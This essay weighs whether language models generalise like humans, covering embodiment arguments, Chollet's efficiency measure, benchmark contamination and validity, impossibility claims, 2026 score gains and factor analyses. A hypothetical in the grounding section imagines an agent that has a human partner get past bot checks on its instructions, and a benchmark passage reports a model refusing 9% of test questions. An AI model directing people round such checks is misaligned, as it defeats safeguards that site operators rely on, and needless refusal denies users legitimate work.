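People who think a language model can learn a model of the world from text often cite an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves and found they could work out the position on the board from the network's internal state, which suggested that it had built a model of the board. Spiegel replies that Othello is a special case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas no description completely determines the state of a kitchen. Two people can also play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, which is impossible for a physical task like washing dishes. The network had also learned some shortcuts that don't hold in every game, such as treating square B4 as empty if its token had not appeared before the token for A4.

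Spiegel suspects that language models rely on shortcuts like this on a vast scale. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system with no representation of size could also reject it by using a special rule of grammar that allows apples in fridges but not fridges in apples. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every acceptable combination. Spiegel adds that training to predict the next token favours whatever is easiest to learn, so a model will probably not acquire knowledge of the world if a simpler shortcut works.

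That last principle counts against the example. Ten thousand nouns make about a hundred million ordered pairs, most of which will never appear together in any text. A system that stored a rough size for each noun would need only ten thousand numbers, and it could also judge pairs that weren't in its training data. Here, storing knowledge of the world takes less space than memorising word pairs. Models may not always find this solution, and the Othello shortcuts suggest that they often learn a mixture of the two. We therefore can't tell from the training objective alone which of the two a model has learned, and have to test it on unfamiliar combinations.

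The objection to multimodal models in particular is that developers divide experience into parts and then try to join them. Spiegel argues that the vectors a model uses to represent both images and text don't contain everything relevant to a concept, because separate decoders fill in the details for each medium. Different training objectives may lead the decoders to fill in different details. The same instruction can also correspond to many movements, just as the same picture can have many captions. People, by contrast, use overlapping mental systems to read, see, speak and move. Spiegel would use one perceptual system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around.

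Part of this complaint is out of date. One version of Gemma 4 has no separate vision encoder, so developers have moved some way towards the single perceptual system that Spiegel recommends. They have made less progress towards a single action system, and most of the training still consists of examples that people produced. Spiegel's best point is that the models learn from concepts people have already formed and written down, whereas a person can form a new concept from a few encounters and keep using it. Better integration of images and text would not obviously help models do this.

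### LeCun's case in 2026

The best-known advocate of the view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, then left and raised a reported $1 billion for a company called AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI is building world models, which predict how an environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. LeCun accepts that language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols, but thinks they will not lead to real intelligence. He now has a large financial stake in being right, as do the executives who say that AGI has arrived.

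In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language had turned out to be easy for machines, unlike the real world. According to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech, language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but most information from the physical world is much less predictable. As evidence, LeCun said that no robot can do tasks without any training and that nobody has built a fully autonomous ("level 5") car, whereas any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

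LeCun had used the same example in July, in an exchange with the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson. He answered Wilson with three comparisons that support rather different conclusions: the teenager who learns to drive, a ten-year-old, and a house cat.

The teenager learns to drive in a few hours, but only after roughly 90,000 waking hours of watching things move and steering a body around them. A fair comparison with a model's pre-training has to count those hours too. Still, very little of that experience was driving, so the teenager has carried it over to a new kind of task. Machines are worse at this kind of transfer but can end up driving better. Arvind Narayanan notes that self-driving cars, after more than 15 years of tests on public roads, are already much safer than human drivers. The example is therefore good evidence of how far people generalise from little practice,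 but it gives little reason to think that machines can't master physical skills.

A ten-year-old can often do a simple household chore the first time someone asks. This is closer to the zero-shot performance that people want from a robot. It is a low standard, and most adults would consider meeting it part of ordinary intelligence. A cat can judge a jump onto a narrow shelf without knowing a single word, which shows that physical skill doesn't depend on language. Reasoning might likewise not depend on physical skill, so a machine might reason well even if it can't jump. The cat is therefore evidence that language models lack an ability, but not that their other abilities depend on it.

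### Comparing a child's data with a model's

LeCun also has an argument with numbers, which he repeated in an interview that 杨 (2026) describes in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which LeCun says is nearly all the publicly available text on the internet. Each token takes about 3 bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 2 megabytes a second reach the brain through the optic nerve. With the higher figure for tokens, the totals are:

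- **Model:** 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes.
- **Child:** 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun estimates that the text used to train a large language model and the visual data a small child has taken in each amount to about 100 terabytes. A person would need thousands of years to read that much text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

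The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Visual data is highly redundant, since each moment looks much like the one before. Two seconds of staring at a wall produce 4 megabytes of data, about as much as the text of ten novels at 3 bytes per token. LeCun has a partial reply, which is that the retina has already compressed the signal before it reaches the optic nerve, and that redundancy can be useful because a learner can predict what happens next only if the next moment depends on the last. But these points concern what a child can learn from seeing, and they don't make the two totals comparable.

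People blind from birth are a more direct problem for the calculation. They receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data and still reach full human intelligence, so that data can't be necessary. Their case is evidence against using the capacity of the optic nerve to measure what having a body contributes, but not against the importance of having one, since they still hear, touch and move.

The conclusion also concerns models trained only on text, while the leading models also train on images and often on video. If the quantity of data were the obstacle, developers could easily remove it, since sixteen thousand hours of video is not much for a company that owns a video site. How the models learn from video may matter more, since the usual training loss is computed only on the words. A child also affects what is in its 115 terabytes by choosing where to look and, for example, by pushing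 a cup off the table and seeing what happens. LeCun's argument for world models is stronger when it rests on this difference than on the number of bytes.

### Grounding without a body

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They point out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of animals such as chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans. They suggest that embodiment may be what turns "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, into actual general intelligence.

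Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026) take a middle position in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as a consistent, causal connection between symbols and things outside them, which can be digital. For example, when a program edits a file, runs it and gets an error message, that message comes from something other than text prediction.

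They define intelligence by four properties and ask what each requires:

1. **Motivation** requires grounding, because a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another.
2. **Prediction** doesn't require grounding, as language models have shown.
3. **Understanding causes** requires interaction with an environment that follows consistent rules, so that the agent can learn which changes its own actions produce.
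4. **Learning from experience** requires feedback from outside about which results are good, and a way to improve on them.

None of the four requires a body, so they conclude that intelligence doesn't either. They illustrate this with an imagined language model that works on the internet, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools, and has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes, compare the returns from different methods, and do more of what worked. A human partner would transfer money and get past bot checks, but only on the model's instructions.

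Ma and Narayanan have a good answer to the claim that only embodied agents have ever been intelligent, which is that the physical world may be the only environment so far that was demanding enough to produce intelligence. Their disagreement with Fellous and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. The workshop report counts some simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on their surroundings, so an agent with a simulated body would be consistent with both papers.

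But the conclusion depends heavily on Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence as mastery of one's environment. By that definition, an agent in a digital environment doesn't need to understand physical objects. People's environment includes kitchens and car parks, so an agent could be intelligent in this sense and still fall far short of human-level generalisation. Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably become intelligent first through embodiment, and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, even though a system could in theory learn it from recordings.

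Bakshi, a lawyer who compares evidence from several disciplines, comes to a similar view. He considers embodiment well supported as an account of how people form concepts. Some patients, for example, reason normally but make poor decisions after they lose access to signals from their own bodies. But he finds that the strong claim, that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". We have only one clear case of general intelligence to study, so we can't tell which of its features are essential.

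Bakshi instead defends the claim that bodily experience provides mental structures that language training alone can't. He thinks this still applies to robots that run on vision-language models. A child handles cups before learning the word "cup", whereas these systems learn what cups are from text and pictures and only later learn to move a gripper towards one. Bakshi calls this a "developmental inversion". Whether the order matters is hard to settle by argument. If it does, such robots should make mistakes that a child would not, especially with objects that look familiar but feel or move in unexpected ways.

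## The view that test scores do not show generalisation

Some critics argue that a test score shows how well a system does on the tested tasks but not how it learned them, so the score is a poor guide to how the system would do on other tasks. For example, a child who has handled cups and a model that has only read about them could get the same mark on a written test about cups. This criticism doesn't depend on whether intelligence needs a body, because it applies equally to chess and contract law. Most of these critics think better tests could solve this problem, but a few think that no machine will ever have general intelligence, whatever it scores.

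### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill at a task from intelligence. He argued that a developer can reach almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge, so skill alone doesn't show how well a system generalises. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, explains this as the ability to adapt to new problems that the system's developers did not anticipate.

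In simplified form, the measure is the average, over all the tasks, of

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet defines the last three quantities by reference to the shortest program that would solve the task to the required standard:

- **Generalisation difficulty** is the fraction of that program that a learner could not get from the shortest program that fits the practice examples. It is near 0 if practice covers the test and near 1 if practice gives hardly any hint of it.
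- **Prior knowledge** is the fraction that the system has before practice starts.
- **Experience** is the fraction that practice supplies and the system did not already have.

Suppose that two systems each win 80% of their games at a new board game. System A knew only the rules and played 20 practice games. The developers of system B built in some strategies and let it play a million games, which covered most of the positions it later met. With invented numbers, the calculation for this one task is:

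| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Result | 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2 |

The scores are equal, but A is six times as intelligent by this measure because it worked out more with less help. If someone changed the rules, A would probably adapt sooner. The measure also distinguishes between the slow and fast chess masters, whom Chen, Belkin and colleagues treated as equals.

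Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every task and outsiders don't know how much of a task a model's pre-training already covered. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, including the interactive ARC-AGI-3, approximate the measure with puzzles that need little prior knowledge. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that everything we call intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right, since how quickly a surgeon learned an operation matters to a hospital that needs someone to learn a new one, even if it doesn't matter to the patient.

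### Test questions in the training data

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. Each problem gives a model a description of a real fault in open-source software and the code from before the fault was repaired. Hidden tests then check the model's repair. The code and the original repairs are public, so they can end up in training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they remembered. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem, and Google's model gave the line numbers of one repair.

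Memorisation also seems to have raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

Other faults in the benchmark lowered scores. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the tests rejected correct repairs, for example for not using a function name that the description had never mentioned. These faulty problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no memory of the repairs would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9% and had risen by only six points in six months.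 Faults in the benchmark may have caused some of that slowdown.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, contrast these scores with those on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models scored only about 23% at its release. They acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. Within eight months the best score on the public tasks had risen to 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, so the low early scores did not show a lasting limit. But OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken, and withdrew its advice to use the benchmark. Even if the top model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests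 required, although OpenAI had earlier found much less contamination here than in SWE-bench Verified.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for the wording of test questions, which misses questions with the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such rewordings in the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They then trained Olmo 3 and other models on rewordings, some found and some generated. The models improved on held-out questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on questions that were only about similar subjects gave no such improvement. The models had therefore generalised, but only to new questions of a familiar type, and testing them on held-out questions from the same benchmark would not have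 revealed how narrow the improvement was.

### Training aimed at the test

A score can also mislead without any leak if developers treat it as a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Landgrebe and Smith recount that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and published only the best result. This inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. If chance moves each rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest-rated of ten identical versions will on average be rated about 15 points too high.

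As developers keep improving on the same benchmark, it can become saturated, meaning the top scores are too close together to separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks. Their index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when there is no gap. They found high saturation, defined as an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

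The figure of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace the number of questions with its square root, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. A test with 10,000 questions then counts as if it had 100. If its top models score about 90%, this method rates a two-point gap as high saturation, although the gap would be a clear difference with the full 10,000 questions. When they used the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order changed little. Their finding that hidden test questions don't prevent saturation is also tentative, since only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

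Saturation is not always a fault, because when every good model scores near the top of a valid test, the models may simply have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. The test's validity has to be established separately.

### Tests that do not measure what they name

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it claims to measure. A test of "mathematical reasoning" could lack construct validity even if no questions had leaked and the answer key were correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions from a school competition that bans calculators. The setters chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model would handle larger numbers.

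Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Nearly half of the articles that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition. The benchmarks in the 46.6% of articles without validity evidence may still be valid, but readers have to take that on trust. Most of the benchmarks developers now rely on also came out after the period the review covers.

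Benchmark answer keys are sometimes wrong, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors by comparing the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. This statistical method estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, so questions that don't fit the general pattern stand out. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Many errors came from older benchmarks whose questions the designers had reused without checking.

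Scores can also depend on wording. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. A person who can add can do so whatever names appear in the problem, so a model that fails when the names change has learned something narrower than arithmetic. The studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models may be less sensitive to wording.

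Even benchmarks built to resemble paid work may not measure a separate ability. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations scored on twelve benchmarks, four of them based on professional or multi-step computer work. One general factor (a single statistical dimension) accounted for most of the differences on every test, so the four work benchmarks did not form a group of their own. Several factors predicted the work scores slightly better than one did, but this was also true of the academic tests. A high score for "professional work" therefore adds little to what the academic scores already show.

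### The claim that general AI is mathematically impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend a much stronger thesis. In their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and again in their paper of October 2026, they argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review that shares the book's title, called this perhaps the strongest argument ever made against it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

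1. AI is the application of mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
5. A machine with human-level intelligence is therefore impossible.

"Complex" here means more than complicated, and Simon (2023) describes the seven features that define it in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. They include parts and boundaries that change, an energy supply that keeps the system from reaching equilibrium, and chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later.

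Non-ergodicity is the most mathematical of the seven. In a non-ergodic process, the average over many cases differs from what happens to one case over time. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate it with a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round. But a player with $100 who wins once and loses once ends up with $90, and in the long run almost every player loses nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning assumes future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. They say human life keeps producing new situations, so a small error on past data doesn't guarantee a small error on future data.

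However, a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. The odds in the gamble never change, so a program that had watched a few thousand rounds could estimate them well. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems lack this kind of regularity. If so, the irregularity makes them hard to learn, and showing that a system is non-ergodic doesn't show that it is irregular. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove that a model will fail. People have no guarantee either when they apply what they learned last year to this year's problems.

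A common reply to the thesis is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer could in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is only a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can obtain. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but the developers of language models are not trying to do that.

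AI developers train systems instead of modelling each ability themselves, and a system may learn to do what nobody can model. Nobody has written down equations for recognising a friend's face, yet networks learn to recognise faces from examples. Rapaport points out that people build steam engines without being able to analyse them completely. Astral Codex Ten's anonymous *Your Book Review* (2023) makes the same objection: "we build stuff we don't understand all the time!"

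Landgrebe and Smith answer that a trained network is itself a huge, implicit mathematical model and so has the same limits. They are right that it is a model, but it need not be an exact model of a brain. Simon compares simulating intelligence to simulating hurricanes. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can simulate a realistic one. Likewise, an intelligent machine would have to behave as intelligently as people do, but would not have to match any particular person. Simon also asks in what sense people cope with hurricanes and stock markets. If they cope by using rough, faulty models, such models are enough. If they don't cope, a machine doesn't have to either in order to equal them.

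The third premise is therefore the weakest, but the fourth is also flawed. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly say that *existing* mathematics can't model complex systems, and then conclude that no mathematics ever could. They give no proof of this comparable to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Their argument does give a reason to expect errors when conditions change, but people make those errors too.

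### What evidence would change the critics' minds

Critics who object only to current tests want tasks that experts wrote after the model's training ended, with scoring that other experts have checked. They also want improvements that carry over to related benchmarks, which Spiesberger and colleagues did not find after training on reworded questions. Those who follow Chollet also want to know how much help the model needed. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match humans' learning efficiency. Researchers can test for this by giving people and a model the same unfamiliar task and the same practice, then comparing how fast they improve. A model that kept up with people on many kinds of task would satisfy most of these critics, even if it had needed far more data in pre-training. Strict followers of Chollet would still ask how much of each task that data had already covered.

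No result of this kind would refute the impossibility thesis. Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty benchmarks don't prove it, because it concerns every possible machine. But they predict that machines will fail constantly renewed tests that developers can't optimise for, because machines can't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, the claim about absent sequences is already false, since the AI-generated proof on the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 was such a sequence. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and that they mean open-ended surroundings. But they are also confident that any test of reliability in such surroundings would become a target for optimisation, so they could attribute any success to optimisation.

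Landgrebe and Smith do offer a criterion in their book. According to Rapaport, they treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. But they also hold that no adequate mathematical model of conversation can exist. However well a machine talked, they could say that it would fail in some conversation it had not yet had.

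## How far test scores across knowledge areas have risen

Few critics of benchmarks deny that scores have risen steeply. The table lists seven tests in different fields, each with a score from around its launch, a later score, and a human baseline where there is one.

| Test | Score at launch | Later score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | above 90% (by 2025) | about 90%, an estimate for experts |
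| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 81% for experts, 22% for skilled non-experts |
| MMMU (university questions with images) | 56% (GPT-4V, November 2023) | 84% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 76% to 89% for final-year students |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | none |
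| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a revised version (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | none |
| GDPval (professional work) | 47% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | about 74% wins or ties (by April 2026) | each task compares the model with a professional |
| Multimodal Knowledge Agent (professional work with visual files) | 57% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | – | none |

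MMLU and GPQA are now mainly of historical interest. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and GPT-3 scored less than 20 points above that. The best scores have since flattened out. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits a curve to them that levels off at about 94%, and errors in the answer key may explain much of the remaining 6%.

The human baselines for GPQA Diamond partly reflect how its questions were chosen. The benchmark includes only questions whose answers experts could agree on and most non-experts got wrong, which raises the experts' score and lowers everyone else's. This is why skilled non-experts with web access scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. A model that scores 96.0% is ahead of the experts even though the selection favours them.

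On MMMU, the students answered questions in their own subject, and GPT-5 scored higher than a typical student but lower than the best. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists results on about forty tests but omits MMMU.

Part of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam comes from giving models tools. The paper that introduced the test reported 8% for a model without tools, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for a model with them. Scores for the same model also vary with the set-up. OpenAI lists the earlier Claude Fable 5 at 63.8% with tools, while *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives 53% from an independent test in which the model refused 9% of the questions. But this 11-point difference between set-ups is small compared with the overall rise of 66 points.

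FrontierMath Tier 4 has few problems, so each one has a large effect on the score. Most of the scores in OpenAI's announcement are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the revised version has 41 problems and that GPT-6 Astra solved all but one. Without a human baseline, the score shows that the test is no longer hard enough for the model, but not how a working mathematician would do on it. Most mathematicians would probably do badly on problems outside their own field.

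### Tests of professional work

GDPval compares models directly with people. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, chosen as the best-paid mostly digital ones in large sectors of the US economy. The tasks require real work products, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field compares unlabelled versions by a model and a professional, then chooses one or calls it a tie. CoinGeek reported that when OpenAI announced the test in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47% of 220 tasks and GPT-5 on 38.8%.

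This measure counts ties as successes, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%, the figure readers often take as equality. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, for example, the model would win 40%, tie 20% and lose 40%, for a score of 60%. In general, it would score (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is the share of ties. The models of September 2025, at 47%, were therefore further below the professionals than a comparison with 50% would imply. The later score of about 74% is above equality unless nearly half of the comparisons were ties.

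More recent rankings leave the professionals out. GDPval-AA, a version run by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, rates models against one another the way chess players are rated. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points and the next model has 1857, so the leader should win about 51% of their comparisons. Such a rating can keep rising, but it doesn't measure how good the work is by a professional's standards.

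The Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, built by Google DeepMind, is closer to the visual work people do in their jobs. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes 200 unpublished tasks in ten industries that require a model to study files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans and then produce a report, a spreadsheet or a marked-up image. Another AI model grades the result against about 70 criteria written by experts. The headline score counts only the harder criteria, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 57% does not mean that it completed 57% of the jobs. It might have met every basic requirement and still have left a flaw in each job that would lead a client to send the work back. No single model led in all ten industries.

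Scores on these tests are lower than on examinations, which fits the view that knowledge is easier for models than work. But a first score of 57% is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because the benchmark uses the harder criteria in order to separate strong models, and few people would publish a new test that models already pass. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also started low.

### Mathematical problems that nobody had solved

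All these tests have an answer key or a set of criteria, and a model may have seen something similar in training. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, and in 2026 AI systems solved many such problems.

Two of the results in OpenAI's announcement concern gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes are 2 apart, like 11 and 13, but they have only proved this kind of result for larger gaps. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term that had not changed for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps.

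AI also helped solve more famous problems. OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force. On the same day, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

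A list of successes doesn't show how many problems the systems failed on, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by a LessWrong user called djbinder, starts from the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. It counts 32 as resolved in the previous six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a year. Counterexamples, which sometimes need only a long search, made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

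The models found proofs that mathematicians who knew the same techniques had not found. The models may have combined known techniques, as critics said of the earlier Erdős proofs, but mathematicians do that too.

The effort is harder to compare with a person's. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, which is roughly what 440 people work in a year. People also contributed ideas. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proofs are correct whoever had the ideas, but they are better evidence of what large, partly human efforts can now do than of how far one model generalises by itself.

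### How factor analysis looks for a single ability

Scores have risen together in so many fields that a single ability might explain the increases. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a "general intelligence" explains why. Factor analysis measures how much a single dimension could account for the variation in test scores.

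In a hypothetical example, many models take twelve tests, and the scores on every pair of tests have a correlation of 0.73. (A correlation of 1 means that one score determines the other exactly and that higher scores go together, while 0 means that higher scores have no tendency to go together.) Rescaling the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 makes the total variance 12. The correlations then form a grid of twelve rows and twelve columns, with 1 where a test is paired with itself and 0.73 everywhere else.

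The aim is to find the weighted combination of the twelve scores that captures the most variance. Its weights are the grid's first eigenvector, and the variance it captures is the first eigenvalue. In this example no test differs from any other, so the weights are equal and the eigenvalue is simply the sum of a row:

1 + 11 × 0.73 = 9.03

The largest eigenvalue is 75% of the total of 12. Each of the other eleven is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, or about 2% of the total. One number for each model would therefore summarise its twelve scores fairly well.

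The percentage also depends on the number of tests. Five tests with the same correlation of 0.73 would give 78%. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, the first dimension would capture 20% of the variance in five tests and 8% in twelve. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

### What the analyses of models found

The 0.73 in the example comes from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, where Ilić and Gignac report it as the average correlation between twelve tests. They took results for 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024 and reduced them to 591, mostly by removing near-copies. The actual correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.99. Their general factor accounted for 66% of the variance instead of 75% because their statistical model also separated out variance specific to each test and allowed for a second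 factor, covering knowledge and reading. In people, mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

The factor is stronger in models partly because of the tests. Nine of the twelve consist of questions from MMLU, and three of those nine draw on its elementary mathematics section. The tests are also long, and fatigue doesn't affect models, so chance affects their scores less than people's. The average correlation on the six shortest tests was only 0.63. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which makes the remaining scores more consistent.

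Analyses of newer models found much the same. The table shows how much of the variance the first dimension captured in each.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| 156-model analysis, March 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and found that all ten tests depended strongly on the one factor. Zhu's 96 configurations can include the same model more than once, with different settings. Zhu also found that models' average scores on eleven tests predicted about 77% of the variation in their scores on a twelfth, when the twelfth was a test of professional work.

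Researchers disagree about how many factors there are beyond the first. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60, and notes that the number depends on the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests and models. But nearly all the studies find a large first factor, so what it represents matters more than how many others there are.

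### Whether the factor is only size and date

Models might show a general factor across tests because newer and larger models are better at almost everything. Similarly, if someone tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading, arithmetic and the long jump, a strong general factor would appear because older children are better at all three. Shoe size would be a good measure of that factor, even though reading doesn't depend on foot size, because older children also have bigger feet.

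Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the factor's correlation with the number of parameters was 0.54 (0.62 by rank), so size accounts for well under half of its variation. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. Developers seldom publish the size of their leading models today, so Zhu used release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Epoch AI cautions that comparing models released years apart makes tests look more alike than they are, because such models differ on almost any task.

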